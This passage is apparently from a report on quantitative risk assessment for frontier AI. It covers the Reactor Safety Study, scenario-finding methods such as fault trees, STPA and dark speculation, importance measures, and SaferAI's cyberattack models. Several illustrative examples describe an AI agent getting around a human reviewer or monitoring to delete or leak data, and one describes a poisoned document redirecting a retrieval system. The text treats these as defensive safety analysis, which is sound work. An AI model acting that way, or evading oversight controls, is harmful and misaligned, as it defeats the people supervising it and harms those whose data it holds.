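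The hardest objection to overall risk levels to answer is that a regulator can't use one to decide what to do. A breakdown by scenario shows where the risk is, but not how much it would cost to reduce. A scenario that accounts for half the risk may have no practical safeguard, while a small software change could remove one that accounts for a twentieth. The regulator needs an estimate of how much each safeguard would lower the risk and what it would cost. Many safeguards affect several scenarios, so the assessor has to recalculate the total risk with each safeguard in place.

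Documentation also can't remove the need to choose weights. An assessor who combines a death this week with a fatal cancer in twenty years has to decide how much each counts. She can publish her choice, and readers can disagree with it, but the total still depends on it.

### The Reactor Safety Study

This choice caused trouble for the Reactor Safety Study. In 1957, the US government had estimated how much harm a large reactor accident could do, but not how likely one was, because nobody then thought the probability could be estimated. In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission set out to estimate both. The engineer Norman Rasmussen led the study, which took three years and millions of dollars. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it in October 1975 as WASH-1400.

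Rasmussen's team used event trees, which trace what could follow from a failure, and fault trees, which trace what could have caused one. The team assigned probabilities to the branches and combined them into an overall probability of a core melt. It studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 100.

When the NRC announced the study, it said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. It also said non-nuclear accidents that did comparably large financial damage were about 1,000 times more likely than nuclear ones. It put a person's chance of dying from injuries in a reactor accident, if they lived near a nuclear plant, at 1 in 5 billion a year. These figures appear in papers that Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the commission's staff, later sent to a licensing appeal board.

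The study's executive summary made similar comparisons between nuclear accidents and dangers such as car crashes and hurricanes. It counted only early deaths from nuclear accidents, leaving out later cancer deaths. Reviewers of the draft had repeatedly asked the team to label the figures "early fatalities", but the team kept "fatalities". The cancer estimates elsewhere in the study were also uncertain. Lewis and colleagues found that they would be 1.5 to 4 times as high if all radiation-induced cancers followed a different, plausible pattern over a person's life.

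People who doubted the details did not always doubt the overall risk estimate. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing told Rasmussen that the government's regulatory staff thought the study team had been optimistic about some consequences of an accident. The staff still agreed that the risk was very low and smaller than most other risks.

### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall was not satisfied with the study, particularly its executive summary, and in July 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts to review it. The group, led by Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California at Santa Barbara, reported in September 1978.

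The reviewers could not say whether Rasmussen's team had put the overall probability of a core melt too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had understated the uncertainty. The team had said its result could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. The reviewers thought this was too small, though they had no time to work out a better figure. Harold Lewis said in a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he believed Rasmussen agreed.

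One of the reviewers' examples shows how a probability can hide a bad assumption. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many of its safety systems. The last four of its eleven pressure relief valves failed after five and a half hours. An earlier failure would have been more dangerous, so Rasmussen's team calculated how likely that had been. It assumed that the valves could fail at random at any moment, with an average time to failure of five and a half hours, and got a probability of 63%. But the valves had stopped because their shared air supply ran out. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next. Readers could not see this mistake in the team's final estimate that the fire had about a 1 in 300 chance of leading to a core melt.

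The reviewers found the mistake because the calculation was in an appendix. Other calculations were much harder to follow. The report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and the reviewers complained that they had to go from the main report to one appendix after another without reaching an answer. They called this a major failing because it made the study so hard for other experts to check. Few people could verify the total that Rasmussen's team had produced.

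The executive summary was the most widely read part. The reviewers called it "a poor description of the contents of the report" and thought it was really a soothing public statement about reactor safety.

They nevertheless thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They trusted it most for ranking accident sequences by importance, and advised against using its absolute probabilities uncritically in regulation or public policy. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was much lower than the upper limit that experience alone could establish.

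The NRC accepted the review's findings on 18 January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to keep using the parts of the study that rested on enough data, and supported wider use of the method. *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979) instructed the staff to send the review to every known recipient of the study.

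Stephen Lewis, the lawyer, also enclosed a survey of how the NRC's staff had used the study. The staff had often mentioned it but had seldom relied on it for a licensing decision. The survey found only three uses that needed reconsideration, including one in which the staff had used the overall probability of a core melt as a benchmark for a safety target. It also found that most of the NRC's letters about the study had not properly explained the uncertainties. The overall figure seems to have reassured people more than it guided decisions.

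Even so, the NRC needed an overall judgement. Four days after the policy statement, Commissioner Gilinsky asked for a brief public explanation of why the NRC licensed reactors at all, which he said press and congressional interest had made urgent (Gilinsky, 1979, *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*). He expected the explanation to rely heavily on the safety record and the NRC's reviews of reactor design. A list of accident sequences would not have answered the question, because the public wanted to know whether all of them together were unlikely enough.

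### Small leaks and Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The steam generators lost their water supply, and a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

Six months before the accident at Three Mile Island, Lewis and colleagues wrote that Rasmussen's study had identified small coolant leaks, transients (disturbances such as the loss of a pump) and human error as important contributors to the overall risk. They complained that the NRC's priorities in research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. All three factors played a part in the accident.

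The episode is good evidence that a breakdown can be more useful than a total. An official who knew only that nuclear risk was very low had no reason to work on small leaks, but one who had read the list of contributors to that risk did. The breakdown also kept more of its value than the total after reviewers examined the study.

This example is much weaker evidence for reporting scenarios without numbers. Small leaks stood out because Rasmussen's team had estimated how often they would happen and what could follow. On an unranked list, they would have been one entry among many, and a list ranked by worst possible harm would probably have put larger pipe breaks above them.

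The breakdown was also wrong in places. The team did not treat fire as an important cause of accidents, even though the Browns Ferry fire happened seven months before the study came out. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as the team had concluded. Where the breakdown was right, the NRC still did too little about it in the three and a half years before the accident.

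Better reporting could have prevented some of the damage to the study's reputation. The team could have labelled the deaths correctly and given wider margins of error. A strength-of-knowledge rating would have put "weak", or at best "moderate", beside the figure of 1 in 5 billion, and the NRC might have hesitated to include it in a press release.

### Showing several pathways at once

Adding scenarios together is harder for AI assessors than it was for Rasmussen's team, whose sequences all ended in a core melt. AI scenarios may end in fraud, a blackout or an epidemic. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that even a single type of AI risk may have no dominant scenario, only a family of scenarios that affect one another. They ask how assessors can keep an estimate easy to interpret and useful for decisions while still showing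 its uncertainty and the many pathways to harm, but their review deliberately offers no solutions. They worry about "premature closure around simplified risk scores" and note that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to measure at all.

One option is to put the total, the main pathways and the strength-of-knowledge ratings in the same table. The example below uses invented figures.

| Pathway (invented) | Chance a year of more than $1 billion in harm | Strength of knowledge |
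|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attacks on hospitals | 0.5% to 2% | Moderate |
| Attack on the power grid | 0.05% to 0.5% | Weak |
| Epidemic | 0.001% to 0.1% | Weak |
| At least one of these, if independent | 0.55% to 2.6% | Moderate |

A regulator can compare the total in the bottom row with a limit and use the other rows to decide what to work on. Every row needs its own knowledge rating, because a rating for the total alone can hide how little the assessor knows about the most dangerous pathway, an epidemic. Most of the total comes from ransomware, so an assessor could fairly call the knowledge behind the total "moderate". But the estimate for an epidemic spans a factor of 100, and moving it from the low end of that range to the high end adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the total.

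The table still leaves out how the pathways interact. A ransomware attack that shut down hospitals during an epidemic would do far more harm than the same attack in an ordinary year, but no row shows this. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing the results. If a model that includes interactions gives a much higher total than one that leaves them out, the regulator knows that the interactions matter and that she should ask for better evidence about them.

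## How risk scenarios are found

A scenario can appear in a table only if somebody has thought of it. Rasmussen's team could calculate how much the check valve added to the risk of a core melt because they had included the valve in their diagrams. Assessors search for scenarios in several ways, which differ mainly in where the search begins.

### Backward from a harm

To build a fault tree, an analyst chooses a harm, called the top event, and works out what could cause it. She then does the same for each cause until the events are simple enough for her to estimate their likelihood. Gates connect each event to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes must happen for the event to occur, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

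Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to maintain its computer systems, and the top event is the permanent loss of its patient records. Three things have to happen:

- The agent issues a command that deletes the records (D).
- The command gets past a human reviewer, because she approves it by mistake (R) or because the agent has an administrator account that lets it skip the review (A).
- The backup is lost too, because it was already faulty (B) or because the same administrator account lets the command delete it (A).

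In symbols:

loss = D AND (R OR A) AND (B OR A)

A cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event would make it insufficient. The minimal cut sets of this tree are {D, A} and {D, R, B}. The set {D, A, B} would also cause the loss, but it isn't minimal, because with an administrator account the agent can destroy the records whether or not the backup is faulty.

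Each minimal cut set outlines a scenario. A single administrator account defeats both of the hospital's seemingly separate safeguards, a reviewer and a backup. Someone inspecting the safeguards one at a time could easily miss this.

The analyst can also add probabilities. Suppose the agent issues a deletion command once in ten years on average. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that it has an administrator account, a 10% chance that the reviewer approves the command and a 5% chance that the backup is faulty. If these events are independent, the first cut set happens about once in 500 years and the second about once in 2,000. Together they cause a permanent loss about once in 400 years, and four-fifths of that risk comes from the administrator account.

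### Forward from a trigger

An event tree works in the other direction. The analyst starts with a triggering event, such as the deletion command in the hospital example, and traces the outcomes that follow if each safeguard works or fails.

| Administrator account? | Reviewer | Backup | Outcome | Probability after a deletion command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Skipped | Deleted | Records lost for good | 2% |
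| No | Rejects the command | Not needed | No harm | 88.2% |
| No | Approves the command | Works | Records unavailable for a time | 9.31% |
| No | Approves the command | Faulty | Records lost for good | 0.49% |

The two rows that end in permanent loss add up to about 2.5%, which again means about once in 400 years. The event tree also reveals the risk of a temporary loss of records, which could delay operations and lead to wrong prescriptions. This is almost four times as likely as a permanent loss, but the fault tree missed it because the first analyst was looking only for causes of permanent loss. The event tree, in turn, can't reveal losses that begin with a different trigger, such as a flood in the data centre.

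Analysts can combine the two directions in a bow tie diagram, which puts the causes of an event on one side and its consequences on the other, along with the controls meant to prevent the event or limit the damage. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend bow ties to AI developers. They report that earlier researchers used fault trees and event trees to analyse a takeover by a superintelligent AI. They doubt that either tree is enough by itself, because an AI catastrophe would involve political and economic forces as well as component failures.

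The hospital example is easy because the analyst can list the parts beforehand. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares assessing a modern AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. If the reviewer rejects a command, a capable agent might try to reach the same result by a route that no analyst has included in a tree.

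### Through the structure of the system

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, begins with a diagram of the whole process. A team takes each section, states what it is meant to do and uses guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late" to think of ways it could deviate. At the hospital, "no review" leads to the administrator account. "More commands" leads to a scenario that neither tree contained, in which the agent issues so many commands that the reviewer starts approving them without reading them.

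In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered HAZOP for AI agents but rejected it because it requires a clear purpose for each section of a system, such as what a pipe in a chemical plant should carry, and makes no allowance for an adversary. They also rejected fault trees and event trees, partly because people could lose control of AI gradually, without any single event to start the tree from.

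They preferred systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which the analyst looks for failures of control. She first lists the losses to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them. She then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part, which actions each controller can take and what information comes back. For every action, she asks how it could be unsafe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) covers four main possibilities, which are easy to apply to the hospital reviewer's power to stop the agent:

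| Type of unsafe action | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The reviewer doesn't stop the agent from deleting records |
| Taken when not needed | She stops the agent while it is restoring records |
| Wrong timing | She stops it after the records have gone |
| Wrong duration | She lets it resume before anyone has found the fault |

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the reviewer might act too late because the alarm reached her late. Timing and duration could be especially difficult to get right, because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it.

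An analyst can also use STPA to find accidents in which nothing breaks. Suppose the hospital's monitoring software raises an alarm within 30 minutes, as designed, but the agent can delete every record in two minutes. A fault tree made up of broken parts and human errors could easily leave out this accident.

Carlucci and colleagues tried the approach on an imaginary but typical AI company that uses a coding agent internally, which they reconstructed from public documents. They began with a related method for checking whether a control plan is complete, and found about 50 points where the published arrangements were incomplete or inconsistent. The documents specified who could expand the AI's use, but not who could pause or restrict it or who had to report incidents. The companies may well have filled these gaps internally. Even so, an assessor who searched only records of past attacks would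 not have thought to ask who can stop the AI.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied STPA to an existing sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It found that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. This is a weak test, since an unstructured analysis may be little more than a brainstorm. The finding also doesn't show that the extra causes are likely enough to matter.

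### Combining actors, targets and vectors

Murray and colleagues needed scenarios they could quantify, so they began with established lists of cyberattackers, their targets and their methods. The actors came from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from amateur hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets came from government lists of critical infrastructure, such as health care and finance. The methods, or vectors, came from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Combining the three lists produced 560 possible scenarios.

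They then pruned the list in two ways. They favoured combinations that had been common in the past, though they added a few new elements for variety. They also removed combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence target. From what remained, they chose scenarios that reflected three effects of AI:

- **Capability:** attackers can do things that were previously too difficult for them.
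- **Throughput:** attackers can make more attempts, or attack more targets at once.
- **Novelty:** attacks that were impossible become possible.

Cybersecurity experts checked the choices.

Pruning makes the work manageable but is likely to discard some of the scenarios that AI changes most. Amateurs seldom attack defence targets because they lack the skill, which an AI model could give them. An attack can also be missing from the historical record because it used to take too many people. Assessors may recover some of these scenarios when they look for novelty afterwards, but only if they check the combinations they removed.

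Small risks add up among the discarded scenarios too. If assessors drop 550 of the 560 combinations, and each dropped combination has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, they have left out a total risk of about 0.55% a year. Assessors could reduce this danger by recording why they dropped each combination and checking those reasons whenever a much better model comes out.

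Some scenarios are missing before the pruning starts, because a list of attackers leaves out accidents like the hospital's, where nobody intends harm. Murray and colleagues want their method to cover loss of control as well, which would require different lists. They do not claim that it works for harms that spread slowly through society, such as disruption to the job market.

Assessors find the steps of an attack by working backward from the harm, much as in a fault tree. They avoid steps whose outcome would change what the attacker does next. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but it reduces the tree to a single chain. At the hospital, a chain of "command, mistaken approval, faulty backup" would account for only a fifth of the risk. The assessors would need a second scenario for the administrator account, which they could write only if they already knew about the account.

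### Starting from what the AI system can do

Wisakanto and colleagues designed their method for assessors who don't yet know which scenarios to look for. They complain that AI assessments keep returning to the same commonly discussed risks. Their assessors instead work through a list of the system's features under four headings:

- **Capabilities:** what the system can do, such as planning or writing code.
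- **Domain knowledge:** what it knows about, such as biology or human psychology.
- **Affordances:** the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act, such as access to the internet.
- **Impact domains:** the parts of the world that it could harm, including individuals, society and the biosphere.

Assessors take one feature of the system at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level, hold everything else constant and ask what new harms become possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. Assessors who applied it to the hospital agent's access rights would soon consider the administrator account.

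The assessors also consider harms from competence and from incompetence. An AI system might carry out a harmful plan well, fail at a useful task, or combine the two by planning skilfully without understanding the side effects. Finally, they look at how pairs of features interact. Larger groups soon become too numerous to examine this way. A system with 50 features has 1,225 pairs but 19,600 groups of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues suggest using known threats and the assessors' own ideas to cover the larger groups.

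For each danger they find, the assessors trace a pathway from the system to the harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can add outside documents to its store of information. Somebody plants a misleading document, which the system later retrieves while answering a routine question, and as a result it sends private data to the wrong person. The assessors can trace this pathway forward from the system's ability to take in documents, or backward from the privacy breach to what made it possible. Searching in one direction can reveal pathways that were missed in the other.

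Wisakanto and colleagues accept that covering so many pathways leaves less time for each. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues call the approach systematic but worry that the choice of scenarios could be overwhelming. Their own 560 combinations covered only cyberattacks, and they still had to discard most.

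The broad search also affects how probabilities are estimated. According to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying the probabilities that a capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. Three rough estimates are much quicker to make than one for every step of an attack. But the probability of misuse makes little sense for the hospital scenario, where the agent deletes the records by mistake.

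### Dimensions and pathways

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six broad risks along seven dimensions. The risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and international conflict.

| Dimension | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
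| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? |
| Competency | Does the harm come from the AI succeeding or failing? |
| Entity | Is the source people, AI or both? |
| Polarity | Is one agent involved, or several? |
| Linearity | Does one step lead to the next, or are there feedback loops? |
| Reach | Does the harm fall on people outside the activity? |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a later consequence? |

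With three options for entity and two for each of the others, there are 192 possible combinations. Chin chose his six risks because they are widely discussed and most of them differ clearly from the others, not by searching all 192. But an assessor could use the gaps to think of more scenarios. For example, none of the six is mainly about an AI system failing at its task, so she might look for accidents like the hospital's.

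Chin then draws one pathway for each risk, from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For a biological attack, the hazard is an AI tool that can help design pathogens, the event is the release of one, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Other risks fit this pattern badly. Chin writes that any event could trigger international conflict, and environmental damage accumulates without a triggering event. An analyst couldn't start an event tree from either description, and Chin does not try to estimate probabilities. His pathways are more useful for deciding where to intervene. If the hazard is something people want, such as AI that can do many jobs well, most of the protection has to come later in the pathway.

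### Dark speculation

All these methods depend on somebody's imagination at some point, but none gives anyone the job of imagining disasters in detail. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes that one group write a detailed story of a catastrophe and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is in a given period and how much damage it would do. An agency would then update its overall estimate of the risk, publish the story and the numbers, and start another round.

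The stories are much more specific than most AI scenarios. One describes a terrorist who uses AI to help carry out a chemical attack on the New York subway, and gives the time of day and the number of passengers exposed. Each story should include at least one turning point where somebody could have prevented the catastrophe by acting differently, so that governments reading it know where they could step in.

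The formal model sorts catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that they have imagined and those that "God alone knows". Each round of writing moves a catastrophe from the last group into the second. For each type of risk, losses build up over time t according to

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

The first two terms are a steady trend and small random changes. Each Z is the loss from one catastrophe, and N is the random number of catastrophes so far. If catastrophes of type k happen λₖ times a year on average and cause an average loss of ξₖ, the expected loss from them is λₖξₖ a year. The writers and underwriters deal only with these sudden losses, so the estimate leaves out harm that builds up slowly.

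Carpenter and colleagues compare this process with an analyst who relies on what has already happened and notices only a share πₖ of each imagined risk. Her estimate of the expected loss differs from theirs by

bias = Σ (πₖ − 1) λₖξₖ

Suppose the writers come up with two catastrophes. The underwriters expect a collapse of the payment system once in 1,000 years, at a cost of $100 billion, and an epidemic once in 10,000 years, at a cost of $2 trillion. The expected losses are $100 million and $200 million a year. An analyst who accounts for only a quarter of each catastrophe's probability counts $75 million of the $300 million. If each catastrophe always costs the same amount, her estimate of the standard deviation of yearly losses is also too low, at about $10 billion instead of $20 billion. The risk therefore looks smaller and more predictable in her estimate than in the underwriters'.

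This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, because an analyst who notices only part of a risk must arrive at a lower figure. The model also measures her error against the underwriters' estimates, which could be wrong too. If the true expected loss in the example were $50 million a year, her $75 million would be much closer than their $300 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' damage estimates but assume that these errors average out to zero. Underwriters who have never seen an AI catastrophe might all be wrong in the same direction.

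The stories could also frighten people into overestimating the risk, which could lead a regulator to ban a useful technology. The paper proposes keeping the two groups apart, so that the underwriters can give a terrifying story a very low probability. This works only if the underwriters stay calm. The model also suggests that speculation brings the greatest benefit early on, before other analysts start to notice the same risks on their own. The agency should stop when another round would cost more than it is worth in better estimates and new ways to prevent harm.

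The model does not resolve how to estimate the probability of such detailed stories. An attack on one particular subway on one particular morning is almost impossible, so a literal estimate would be close to zero. The underwriters could instead estimate the probability of any similar attack, but somebody would have to decide what counts as similar, and two stories might then cover some of the same attacks. The US terrorism insurance exercise that inspired the proposal offers little help, because insurers in it mainly estimate how much an invented attack would cost, not how likely it is.

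Publishing the stories could also help criminals, and it might lead a misaligned AI system to avoid the actions people had prepared for and choose one nobody had imagined. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that some stories may have to stay private, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Coverage | Cost | Repeatability | Ease of adding numbers |
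|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Causes of one chosen harm | Low for a simple system | Good if analysts agree on the parts | High |
| Event tree | Outcomes of one trigger | Low for a simple system | Good if analysts agree on the safeguards | High |
| HAZOP | Deviations in a well-defined process | High | Moderate | Low |
| STPA | Failures of control, even if nothing breaks | High | Limited | Low |
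| Actors, targets and vectors | Deliberate attacks of known kinds | Low to list, high to model | Good for the list, weaker for the pruning | High |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Very broad | High | Moderate | Moderate, in wide bands |
| Chin | Six broad risks, one pathway each | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Dark speculation | Whatever the writers imagine | High, and repeated | Low | Moderate, but hard to add up |

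These ratings are rough. Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on which kind of diagram or model suits which AI risk, and they warn that results are hard to compare when two groups model the same scenario differently.

The broader searches tend to produce scenarios that are harder to quantify. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends building scenarios so that assessors can estimate their likelihood and harm. This is good advice once assessors have found a scenario, but they shouldn't use it to decide what to look for. An assessor who looked only for scenarios she could quantify would find many cyberattacks but might leave out loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues explain that assessors have no standard way to divide a loss of control into steps, no past catastrophe to count and no mature tests of how AI models are inclined to behave.

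The assessor could instead search broadly with STPA or the method of Wisakanto and colleagues, and draw trees only for the scenarios that look serious enough to rank. She still has a reason to keep those trees small. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, while a model with ten has 45. Most assessors treat the quantities as independent, so each extra step increases the number of possible correlations they ignore.

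Poor repeatability matters most to a regulator who compares developers. Carlucci and colleagues expect analysts to draw different diagrams and find different hazards, which they consider normal for methods that rely on judgement. They value STPA partly because it records those judgements for others to examine. But if one developer reports 20 scenarios and another reports 60, the regulator can't tell whether the first has a safer model or a less thorough team. She could ask two teams to search the same system separately. If their lists barely overlap, the number of scenarios depends more on the analysts than on the AI.

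## Ranking scenarios by share of the risk and by size of harm

An assessor who finds 60 scenarios can't work on all of them at once, so she has to rank them. She can rank them by their share of the total risk or by how much harm each would do if it happened. In the System X example, fraud accounts for half of the expected loss, but one pandemic would do two million times as much harm as one fraud.

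To rank scenarios by their share of the risk, an assessor needs each one's frequency and harm, plus the total risk. Any difficulty in adding up risks therefore affects the ranking. To rank them by size of harm, she needs only the harm. AI developers often start from harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that threat modelling typically begins with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. Jackson and colleagues found that researchers have become better at describing catastrophic AI scenarios but still have few systematic ways to compare how important those scenarios are.

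A scenario's share of the risk also depends on what the total measures. Fraud makes up half of System X's expected loss but none of its events with losses above $1 billion. Attacks on the power grid make up 99.9% of those events.

### Importance measures

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades. Suppose a company's AI agent might try to send customer records to an outsider. Monitoring software should raise an alarm, and an engineer should then stop the agent. The records leak if the agent tries (a) and either the software misses it (b) or the engineer fails to act (c). If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, and the three events are independent, the probability of a leak is

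R = 0.1 × [1 − (1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.02)] = 0.0069

Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that would disappear if an event never happened. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the event always happened. If R₀ is the risk when the event is impossible and R₁ is the risk when it is certain, then

Fussell-Vesely importance = (R − R₀) / R

risk achievement worth = R₁ / R

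| Event | Probability | R₀ | Fussell-Vesely importance | R₁ | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: agent tries to send the records | 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.069 | 10 |
| b: software misses the attempt | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 14.5 |
| c: engineer fails to act | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 14.5 |

(Engineers often calculate Fussell-Vesely importance from the minimal cut sets that contain the event, which gives nearly the same answer when the probabilities are small.)

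The two measures rank the events differently, with event a first by Fussell-Vesely importance and last by risk achievement worth. *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) explains that both are needed because a safety feature's worth in reducing risk differs from its worth in controlling it. A company that wants fewer leaks should stop its agent from trying to send records, but to keep the risk from rising, it should take most care not to lose the software or the engineer, since losing either would raise the risk more than 14-fold.

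Risk achievement worth is the same for b and c, even though the software fails two and a half times as often as the engineer, because it measures what happens after a failure, much as a ranking by harm does. When an assessor applies both measures to whole scenarios, Fussell-Vesely importance is each scenario's share of the expected loss, and risk achievement worth comes close to a ranking by harm. A pandemic that was certain to happen once this year would multiply System X's expected loss by about 50,000, and an attack on the grid that was certain to happen would multiply it by about 200.

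The Fussell-Vesely values in the table are overlapping shares of the risk. They add up to 1.99 because every leak needs at least two events and counts towards the importance of each. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) point out in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* that values for single events are also of little use for judging groups of events. For example, the risk would be 14.5 times higher if b, c or both were certain, but 145 times higher if a and b were both certain.

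This causes trouble when regulators use importance to decide which parts of a plant need special treatment. The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* explains that analysts sort the parts into categories by importance and then choose a treatment for each category, without calculating how much it will change the risk. A panel of experts makes the final choice, partly because different measures give different insights. Youngblood, in *Applying risk models to formulation of safety cases*, reviews an alternative in which the analyst looks for a set of parts that would prevent the accident if they all worked.

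### Nine models of cyberattacks

Researchers at SaferAI have tried to find the main contributors to a real AI risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They used their method of multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. They compared attackers without useful AI, attackers with the best AI of late 2025, and attackers with a model that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

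The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Their estimation took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different security professionals, and had one human expert check them for implausible values.

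Expected losses rose with late-2025 AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing rose the most. The ranges were very wide. The table gives the language model's estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies, with the 5th percentile, the most likely value and the 95th percentile in each cell.

| Quantity | With late-2025 AI | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 4 / 12 / 58 | 5 / 18 / 64 |
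| Attempts per group a year | 71 / 215 / 588 | 72 / 250 / 712 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% / 1.6% / 15% | 1.3% / 4.4% / 18% |
| Loss a year | $9 million / $103 million / $1.7 billion | $30 million / $196 million / $2.9 billion |

The top of the range for yearly losses with late-2025 AI is about 200 times the bottom. For attackers without AI, the researchers estimated losses of $102 million by multiplying their best guesses. Comparing this figure with the most likely value with late-2025 AI, which is almost the same, is misleading because the peak of a lopsided distribution can be far below its mean.

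To find out what drove each increase, they used Shapley values, a method for dividing a total among the factors that produced it. When the factors multiply together, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its own increase:

share of factor i = ln(with AIᵢ / without AIᵢ) ÷ sum of the absolute values of these logarithms for all factors

In the invented ransomware attack, the expected loss rose from $6.7 million to $25.7 million. The number of attackers rose 1.2-fold (a share of about 14%), attempts 1.5-fold (about 30%), the chance of success 1.7-fold (about 40%) and damage 1.25-fold (about 17%). A factor that falls gets a negative share.

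None of the four factors was the main driver in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main driver in any of them.

| Scenario | Estimated effect of late-2025 AI |
|---|---|
| Phishing by amateurs | Largest rise in expected loss, with many more attacks |
| Data theft with bought passwords | Many more attacks, but no better chance of success |
| Ransomware, small companies | More attackers and more successful attacks |
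| Ransomware, large companies | Better chance of success, but a lower expected loss, apparently because of smaller ransoms |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | Little help with sophisticated attacks until AI masters the benchmarks |
| State espionage | All four factors fall |

The two falls in expected loss are probably at least partly errors. The language model's explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the ones it was given for attacks without AI, and this can lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same. For the expert whose best guess was $200,000, a range of $100,000 to $400,000 would have lowered the mean from $475,000 to about $217,000.

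On the one scenario that both the language model and the human experts estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The experts' figure for the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. If the model's figures were too low by the same factor in all nine scenarios, the ranking would still be right, but nobody has checked the other eight. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they think are more useful for setting priorities.

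The estimates are also becoming outdated. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it attempted, as Claude Opus 4.6 had. The parts of the risk models that depend on Cybench therefore can't reflect any further improvement in AI. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes several groups building more realistic tests, in which AI models have to break into restricted networks.

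A commenter on SaferAI's summary raised the more basic objection that the risk models leave out how people react to attacks. Profitable attacks attract more criminals, and companies that lose money to them improve their defences. The commenter would rather ask experts to estimate the yearly damage directly. SaferAI's researchers agreed that the omission was a serious weakness and hope to check their detailed models against direct estimates.

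### Bottleneck steps

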